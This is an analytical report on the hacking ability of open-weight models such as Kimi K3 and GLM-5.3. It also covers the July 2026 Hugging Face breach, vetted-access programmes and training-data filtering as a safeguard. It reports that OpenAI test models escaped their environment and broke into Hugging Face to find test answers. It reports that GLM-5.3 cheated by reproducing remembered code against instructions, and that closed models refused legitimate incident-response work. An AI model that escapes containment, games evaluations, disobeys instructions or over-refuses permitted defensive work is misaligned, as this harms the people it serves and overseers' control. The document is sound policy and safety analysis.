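Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hosted model and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, so defenders had a rough idea of its hacking ability a few days before the weights were due.

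On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Still, the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times in ten, so there is little doubt that they were more reliable. Four publicly released closed models had completed the network before Kimi K3 did.

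The gap was wider on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent in this comparison, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 may still have some ability to do this, since a model with a 5 per cent chance on each flaw would fail on all 41 about one time in eight.

Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a small selection of their tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. To measure the most the American models could do, the institutes also switched off outer safeguards, such as filters, that ordinary customers can't switch off. The comparison is a good measure of technical progress, but it understates how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker, who would have to get around the American models' safeguards first.

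### Two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on Friday, 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

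*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that some of the testing took place before the announcement, when Z.AI worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. More than 1,000 of the flaws were of medium or high risk. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, so two weeks was a short head start for repairing this many.

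Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, write that Z.AI said it had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals came with the downloaded weights. Z.AI does not appear to have tested how easily someone could remove those refusals, or to have said what result would have led it to keep the weights private.

The promised two weeks ended on 28 August, and by 6 October the weights had been public for more than a month. GLM-5.3 is slightly larger than Mistral Large 3, with 753 billion total parameters, 40 billion of them active. At 8 bits, its weights fit on the same kind of server, with eight H200 chips. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the permissive MIT licence. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI had not announced a licence for the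 full GLM-5.3 when it launched the hosted version.

### The same base model, trained further

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement to post-training. The company gave the model many more simulated tasks in programming and security, and rewarded it for solving them. Z.AI wanted the model to become better at finding flaws, but its hacking ability developed faster than the company expected, according to the card.

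On Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 found and reproduced 84.5 per cent of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, against 77.2 per cent for GLM-5.2. Some reports said GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5, which scored 83.8 per cent, but that difference is small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 improved more at exploiting flaws. Its ExploitBench score was 54.4 per cent, more than double GLM-5.2's. It solved 130 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks when allowed six hours for each, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

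This result complicates OpenAI's finding that extra training on 264 hacking puzzles made little difference to gpt-oss. Z.AI's training was evidently much broader. The company has not said what it cost, and an attacker with a million dollars might not be able to repeat it. But GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so a well-resourced group could have attempted something similar. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and five weeks later Z.AI had a version of the same base model that was far better at attacking software.

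GLM-5.3 also shows that general ability can be a poor guide to danger. Both it and Kimi K3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in use at the time, but Kimi K3 scored only 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench in Z.AI's comparison. A developer who argued that GLM-5.3 added little risk because an equally capable model was already public would have missed this difference in exploit ability.

### Three scores on ExploitBench

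CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, followed with its own on 30 October. 日本時事新聞 reported the institute's findings, along with the scores from CAISI and Z.AI, in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

| Tester | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | How the tester scored GLM-5.3 |
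|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | 54.4% | 24.4% | Combined successes from three attempts at each flaw |
| CAISI | about 61% | 21.4% | Best of three attempts |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 52.1% | 21.0% | One attempt |

The scores are close, especially given that the Japanese institute allowed only one attempt. It found that GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels on 8 of the 41 flaws. On seven it achieved arbitrary code execution, and on the eighth it gained control over which instruction the program would run next. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. Running all 41 tasks took about 74 hours and would have cost an estimated $679.

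The institute nearly reported the opposite, because in its first run GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 and GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80. The testers then checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to score on 32 of the 41 tasks because it never called the grading tool. They changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it and whether its reasoning mode was on. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points, and GLM-5.2's rose to 3.37. The institute couldn't tell how much each setting had contributed.

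A low score can therefore come from a poor set-up, and testers who expect a weak result may not look for the fault. A poor set-up might also explain why GLM-5.3 scored so far below the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash in Mistral's October comparison, though nobody seems to have checked. The Japanese institute warned that failure under one set of conditions doesn't show that a model lacks an ability, because attackers can change the tools and instructions.

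Government conclusions can also go out of date quickly. On 2 October, the institute reported that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. That finding concerned GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3's weights were already public.

The institute also gave reasons to be cautious about the higher score. It tested V8 alone, but a real browser has other defences, including a sandbox that restricts what hijacked code can do, so taking control of V8 doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the computer. The flaws were also already known, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even working attacks. Success on known flaws doesn't prove that the model can find new ones.

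### Complete attacks and remembered code

Irregular used 13 scenarios based on real incidents to test whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. The model had to choose a route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the scenarios at least once. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, moved between machines and extracted the target data.

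This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 had solved none of the company's multi-stage scenarios, though it often completed the early stages. GLM-5.3 still trailed leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The "at least once" standard is generous, since a real attacker may be discovered on the first failed attempt.

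In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular then reviewed a selection of the successful runs and found that the model had drawn on code it reconstructed from memory in about 80 per cent of them. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one to find the change. That is much easier than finding a flaw that has been in the program all along, so tests of this kind can overstate the danger. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code in this way.

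When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach the right answer. This behavior matters to legitimate users too, because if a company gives the model access to its systems, the model may break a rule to finish a task, and the company will not notice if it checks only the result.

### Anthropic's warning

Anthropic published the most critical assessment on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April because it could build complete attacks without help. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3*, a Donweb blog article, that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues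 concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but the safeguards of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did not reliably stop testers from getting help building attacks.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor that customers can run without paying Anthropic or Z.AI. In *a year to fix security*, a software developer who writes as jyn noted that Anthropic has a financial motive to discourage people from using open models, but thought the company was right in this case.

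The other tests support Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3's ability. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 61 per cent on ExploitBench in September, after giving Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent in July. CAISI may have counted attempts differently in the two reports, so the small lead means little, but the two models were clearly close. Z.AI, which had no reason to help Anthropic's case, gave GLM-5.3 54.4 per cent, also close to Mythos Preview's score. However, GLM-5.3 scored below the best closed models of its time. In Z.AI's comparison, Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5 per cent.

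Anthropic's claim that its own safeguards stopped the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 has less independent support, because Anthropic designed the test and judged its own product. The claim is plausible, but an outside tester would need to repeat the comparison to show how large the difference is.

GLM-5.3 posed a substantial marginal risk in hacking compared with earlier open-weight models. The Japanese institute tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 under the same conditions and found seven cases of arbitrary code execution with GLM-5.3 and none with GLM-5.2. The British and American test also found none with Kimi K3. The evidence of increased risk is much stronger for GLM-5.3 than it was for gpt-oss, whose scores were close to those of rival open models.

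### Why estimates of the lag differ

Later estimates of the capability lag range from three to seven months. On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. On 3 December, Raschka estimated the lag in general ability at 93 days.

| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
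| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking benchmarks combined | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | Leading open-weight models | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

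The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, but a model can catch up on most kinds of work and remain behind in building attacks, as Kimi K3 did. Even within hacking, UK AISI found a longer lag on a complete attack than on short tasks. Raschka's figure therefore doesn't show that open-weight models will match today's closed models at hacking in three months.

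The lag also depends on how time is counted. UK AISI and CAISI compared release dates, so their lag for a given model never changes. Raschka measured how far behind the leading open-weight model was on a particular day, and that figure grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. If GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in early April, it was under five months behind when its weights came out at the end of August. By mid-October, it would have been more than six months behind on the daily count. This difference in counting may explain part of the gap between UK AISI's lower figure and Epoch AI's, although the two also used different tests and models.

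The count also depends on whether it stops when a developer launches a hosted version or when it publishes the weights, which for GLM-5.3 happened two weeks later. Attackers who want a private copy have to wait for the weights, but defenders may need to be ready by the hosted launch if the host's filters are weak.

All these figures measure how long it took to match an existing model, so they can't predict the next lag. UK AISI was right to say in July that its result didn't show whether open-weight models would soon repeat April's jump. GLM-5.3 came close to doing so within weeks, at least in exploiting known flaws.

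### Misuse outside the laboratory

There is much less evidence of what criminals have done with these models than of what the models can do in tests. Two articles on GLM-5.2 forecast criminal use but did not report attacks. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' fears that the model would make advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expected criminals to manage teams of AI agents that would break into networks and extend their access with only occasional supervision. Criminals could run these agents on private machines, where no AI company would see them.

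According to Blanco, by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert could find no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. He took this as a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. OpenAI's own test agents, not criminals with a downloaded model, carried out the summer's best-known AI intrusion, the July breach of Hugging Face.

Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions reported cases in which attackers took over other people's cloud systems and ran open-weight models there, according to 日本時事新聞. The victim then pays for the hardware, whose cost is one of the main obstacles to using large models. These cases don't show how much the models helped the attackers, or that the attackers couldn't have done the same work with older tools. Nothing connects the cases to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 in particular.

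The lack of known attacks is evidence against the most alarming predictions. If GLM-5.3 had let many unskilled people break into well-defended companies, someone would probably have noticed a sharp rise in successful attacks within weeks, even without knowing which model the attackers had used. The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence against less noticeable uses, such as helping an experienced group work faster. Intruders often remain undetected for months, and six weeks is not long for a group to build the model into its methods.

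Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to document. Anthropic has been able to publish accounts of criminals and spies who used Claude because it runs the model and can read the traffic. Z.AI cannot see how people use a copy of its model on someone else's server. Investigators would have to recover the model's files or logs from a seized computer or a victim's system. Comparing the number of published cases would therefore make closed models look more misused than open ones, even if criminals used both equally.

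Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions. Automated systems may download the same files many times, so the download count doesn't show how many people use the model. It also doesn't show who they are or whether they intend harm.

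## What users gain: the Hugging Face breach and the case for independence

One known user of GLM-5.2 is Hugging Face, the American company whose website distributes it. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. When Hugging Face investigated, the closed models it tried first refused much of the work, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

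### What Hugging Face asked for and what it got

The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the security team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of events from the log, list the credentials the attacker had touched, collect traces that would help to recognise the attack elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoys. This meant giving a model real attack commands, exploit code and data from the channels the attacker used to control its programs.

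The team first sent this material to closed models through their commercial interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The disclosure did not name the models. A fuller account followed on 27 July, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same way as launching one.

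Hugging Face then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI (2026) confirms part of this account, stating that Hugging Face had already begun to reconstruct the attack with open-source models when OpenAI staff made contact. OpenAI does not comment on the refusals, which came from a competitor's products.

Some reports give GLM-5.2 too much credit. In its disclosure, Hugging Face credited the model only with the log analysis, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) wrote that the company also used it to detect the breach. A monitoring system had already raised the alarm, using a language model that Hugging Face did not name. The time saved came from using AI at all, so a closed model that accepted the work might have been just as fast.

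The analysis also left some doubt. Rob Lee, former chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach. He says the attacking models had scattered pieces of test code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

### A tool that no vendor can block

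Hugging Face advises security teams to have a capable model they can run themselves, tested and ready before an incident. A filter on a hosted model screens the text of a request, which usually doesn't show who is asking or why, and an investigator's request may contain the same exploit code as an attacker's. Lee adds that asking a vendor for an exception is no substitute for a model the team has already tested.

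A vendor can also lose the right to supply a model, as Anthropic did in June under the American export-control order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order and warning that it weakened the country's cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the order set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research.

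Downloaded weights protect a user against both refusals like those in July and orders like the one in June. Anthropic could have prevented the refusals by adjusting its filters or vetting Hugging Face in advance, but it could not lawfully have ignored the order.

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know what had attacked it. It complained that the attacker had no usage policy to follow, while its own investigators were blocked. The attackers turned out to be closed models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for the test. Ordinary criminals can't get these versions, but they can run an open-weight model without any filter. Releasing model weights therefore helps create the imbalance Hugging Face described, but also gives defenders a way to correct it.

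Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That experience also doesn't justify publishing every stronger model. GLM-5.2, which had been public for only a month, was good enough to read the logs. The largest known improvement in GLM-5.3 was in building working attacks, which matters much less for reading logs. Defenders need to build working attacks if they want to prove that a flaw is real before repairing it, so the case for publishing GLM-5.3 has to rest more on their work than on investigations like this one.

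### Access for vetted defenders

Closed developers can reasonably reply that they can relax safeguards for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user who asks for working attack code for a published flaw, to check that a repair works. GPT-5.5 refuses an ordinary customer but writes the code for a vetted one. OpenAI still blocks requests for help with acts such as stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems, and it expects to widen access as its checks improve.

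Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of the new partners maintain software on which other organisations depend, so many organisations outside the project also benefit.

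Most defenders apply through a broader scheme. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers, the lowest of which covers incident response and malware analysis. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers, according to its help pages.

| Programme | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | No attack development |
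| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks, exploit development | At most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | At most 25 users; review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, checking repairs | The newest models generally keep their standard refusals |
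| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks, controlled research on flaws | Separate approval for the strongest specialised model |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's vetted-access programmes now both cover the kind of investigation Hugging Face carried out. Anthropic already had a simpler version for its Opus models in July, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face had applied. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the breach. The refusals are therefore good evidence that a defender without prior approval can be denied help, but weak evidence against vetted access in general.

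Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only from 9 to 13 July, so a company that applied on the first day might have waited for half of it. Anthropic also warns that the model may refuse some permitted work even for approved users. A security team that relies on a closed model should therefore apply well before it needs the model, and test the model on material from past attacks.

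### Who is left out

Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, or no more than one in a thousand of these. The broader programmes can accept many more, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page from October gives several reasons for refusing an applicant:

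- Anthropic can't confirm who the organisation is or what it does.
- The organisation's main business is not defence against attacks.
- It works in a country where somebody might divert its access or compel it to share that access.
- It mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers, whose suppliers Anthropic treats more cautiously.

These precautions are sensible, but together they exclude some legitimate defenders. A small security firm that protects local hospitals could fail the third test because it is in a country that Anthropic considers risky, but it could still download GLM-5.2 without asking anyone.

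European access to Mythos has improved since April, when senior European banking and regulatory sources knew of no European financial institution that had it, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. The June expansion included organisations in France, Germany, Italy and several other European countries, as well as India and Japan, according to press reports quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The reports described these countries as friendly to the United States.

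Individuals can join only the lower tiers. For Daybreak Blue, OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Most professionals can manage these requirements, but joining doesn't give them reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software must therefore choose between a stronger model that may refuse and a weaker one that probably won't.

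Small companies often hire a security firm instead of employing specialists. Anthropic's approval covers a security firm's own systems, and the firm needs separate approval for each service it sells. Once Anthropic approves a service, the firm's staff may use Claude on a customer's behalf and deliver a finished report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model themselves. A firm can already build such a product on GLM-5.2, because the model's MIT licence allows it.

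Vetted access also leaves the developer in control. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI says that even a commercial contract doesn't guarantee access. Developers keep these powers because they help stop misuse, but the powers also prevent the programmes from offering the independence that Hugging Face recommends. A large company can use a closed model for most work and keep an open-weight one in reserve.

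### Private data and stable versions

Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials in the logs left its systems. The vetted programmes generally require defenders to send their data to the vendor, and offer fewer refusals partly in return for letting the vendor keep more of it. Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations, and is preparing to let eligible organisations store it in cloud systems they control. OpenAI treats a promise to retain no data as a separate arrangement.

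Self-hosted data are only as safe as the machines that hold them. Attackers had just broken into Hugging Face's own infrastructure, and a small organisation may protect its servers less well than a large AI company. The benefit of self-hosting is clearest where the law or a contract forbids sending data to outsiders, or where an attacker could use the data to break in.

Published weights are permanent, which also matters for security tools. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May 2026 and will remove its preview from the API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months later. Customers who have built tools around the model must switch to a newer one and retest everything. A security team with its own copy of GLM-5.2 could repeat an old analysis years later if a court or insurer questioned the result. But the copy would not include information about newer attack methods.

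### What a run costs

UK AISI's July comparison of open-weight and closed models also reported what one run on its simulated company network cost. The run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about one-seventieth of the Opus 4.6 cost.

The cheaper models also got less far through the network, so the price of a run overstates the saving. For a task that a model either completes or fails, a better measure is

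average cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If Opus 4.6 completes a task half the time at $85 per attempt, each success costs $170 on average. At the prices above, GLM-5.2 would be cheaper per success if it succeeded more than 27 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek V4-Pro if it succeeded more than 0.7 per cent of the time. But someone has to identify and discard the failures, which can cost more in staff time than the cheaper model saves. DeepSeek's low price is therefore most useful for work that software can check, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests.

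Attackers pay the same prices. UK AISI was measuring the cost of an attack, and a criminal who can tolerate many failures may gain more from a very cheap model than a company that needs a reliable answer.

### Research that needs the weights

Through a programming interface, researchers can usually see only the text a model returns. With the weights, they can also record the numbers that pass between its layers and change some of them to see how the answers change. They can retrain the model to test whether a safeguard survives. With a closed model, they can do this only as far as the developer's fine-tuning service allows. Government testers also benefit from access to the weights. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted tests of Kimi K3 before its weights were released.

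The breach shows how much outsiders depend on the developer when they don't have a model's weights. After it, OpenAI encrypted the unreleased prototype that had taken part and restricted researchers' access to it. It engaged METR and Redwood Research, which studies the control of AI systems, to assess the models' behaviour, and said both would publish the terms of their engagement. Other researchers can't repeat that assessment. Secrecy is easy to defend in this case, since publishing a model that had just broken into another company would have been reckless. Researchers can study weaker open-weight models freely, but their findings may not hold for the strongest closed ones.

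### The hardware and staff behind independence

Hugging Face was unusually well prepared to switch because its business is running models, so it had suitable chips and staff who knew how to use them. On its disclosure page, a reader asked whether an organisation without an expensive eight-chip server could manage with Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop machines can run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of investigation. That may be true, but the disclosure doesn't cover how well a slower set-up or a smaller model would have handled 17,000 events.

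Hardware may not be the main obstacle in a short emergency. Eight H200 chips, enough to run GLM-5.2, cost about $4,000 for a week at $3 per chip per hour. Renting the server all year costs about $210,000, and an engineer to maintain it could cost as much again. If UK AISI's $46 per run reflects what a host would charge, the rented server would be cheaper only if a company completed at least 13 runs of that size every day, without counting staff.

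Preparation is harder to do at short notice. Someone has to install the model, connect it safely to the company's logs, and learn where it makes mistakes. If the company wants filters or a record of how its employees use the model, it must set those up too. A team that first tries this during an attack may lose more time than if it had waited two days for a vendor's approval.

Download counts, such as GLM-5.3's 410,000 in a month, don't show how many organisations have taken on this work. One download can serve every employee of a hospital, and a company that pays a host doesn't need to download anything. A host is the practical choice for many smaller organisations, but it can see their data and set its own filters.

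## Can safeguards survive release? Experiments with filtered training data

When a model's weights are published, only the safeguards built into the model are certain to remain. The most common of these is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which a skilled user can undo. Researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning the most dangerous material, mainly by removing it from the training data.

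### Why trained refusals give way

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss showed, so a little further training can bring the answers back. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a safeguard can withstand. Researchers often measure it in steps, each of which is one update to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safeguards added after the main training, including those designed to resist tampering, have survived only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them. It also counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have already retrained to disable their safeguards. When UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for hacking ability, the models' safeguards did little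 to hinder the tests.

Unlearning methods are meant to erase the knowledge itself from a model that has already been trained. The usual baseline is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the model's internal activations when it processes text about a chosen subject and keeps them steady for other text. The model's scores on that subject drop at first but recover quickly with further training.

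### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford tested whether safeguards would last longer in a model that had never been trained on dangerous documents. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the choice of documents.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier separates worrying material from ordinary biology in the remaining documents. The team trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents, and running it took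 less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the first 500 billion tokens, both filtered versions left out every document that the word list had flagged. They differed only in the last 50 billion, where the strong filter again removed every flagged document, or 9.4 per cent of documents, while the weak filter used the classifier to keep some of them and removed 5.0 per cent.

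### What the filtered models knew

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, which never presents the options together and instead tests which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

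The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version. On multiple-choice questions they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, lowered scores further. The team found no loss of general ability in tests of everyday reasoning, reading and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area.

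The team then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted learning this material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training lasted. They also still lacked the knowledge after the team trained them on unrelated Wikipedia text, although the same training quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the later safeguards.

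Filtering did not protect the models when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together, but no combination withstood both further training and prompts that supplied the information.

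Many models can now search the web, so this is a serious gap. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the page without the model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not know what to look for or how to connect several papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models.

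### What it costs to undo the filtering

The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06 per cent of the model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such retraining run at about $50, or ten hours on a single H200 chip. Even if retraining a model with 52 billion active parameters, like Mistral Large 4, cost eight times as much, it would be a small expense for a criminal group.

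Getting the right text may be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and those are a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. An attacker would need experts to collect and check the dangerous text itself. That could stop an amateur, but it would be a weaker barrier for a state laboratory and no barrier once somebody shares a retrained copy.

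Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, studied a case where the data are easy to get. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences, and scientists use them to predict how mutations affect proteins. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without proteins from viruses. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for $80 or less, even in the largest model.

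*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) gives a similar warning about Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Some of the excluded knowledge was present in the model's internal calculations even before further training. Leaving a document out of the training data may not prevent a model from learning the facts in it if the model can infer them from related documents.

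### Later trials with language models

Other experiments support the main finding that filtering outlasts unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical knowledge from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using it as a harmless substitute for dangerous biology. They hid individual words and phrases instead of discarding whole documents, and so kept more of the useful surrounding text. Their largest model predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

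Filtering's advantage over RMU in resisting tampering also depended on the filtering method. When Rathi and Radford hid words, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did after RMU, but only one and a half times as much when they removed documents.

The experiments also tested whether a model might need to understand a dangerous subject in order to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model trained with some words hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing many ordinary requests. A developer can therefore use both data filtering and refusal training.

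In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and trained models against the unwanted subject, medicine. They trained the models on filtered text as usual, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction to make the models worse at predicting medical text. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, this raised the amount of medical text needed to restore the knowledge from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, with almost no effect on performance on general text.

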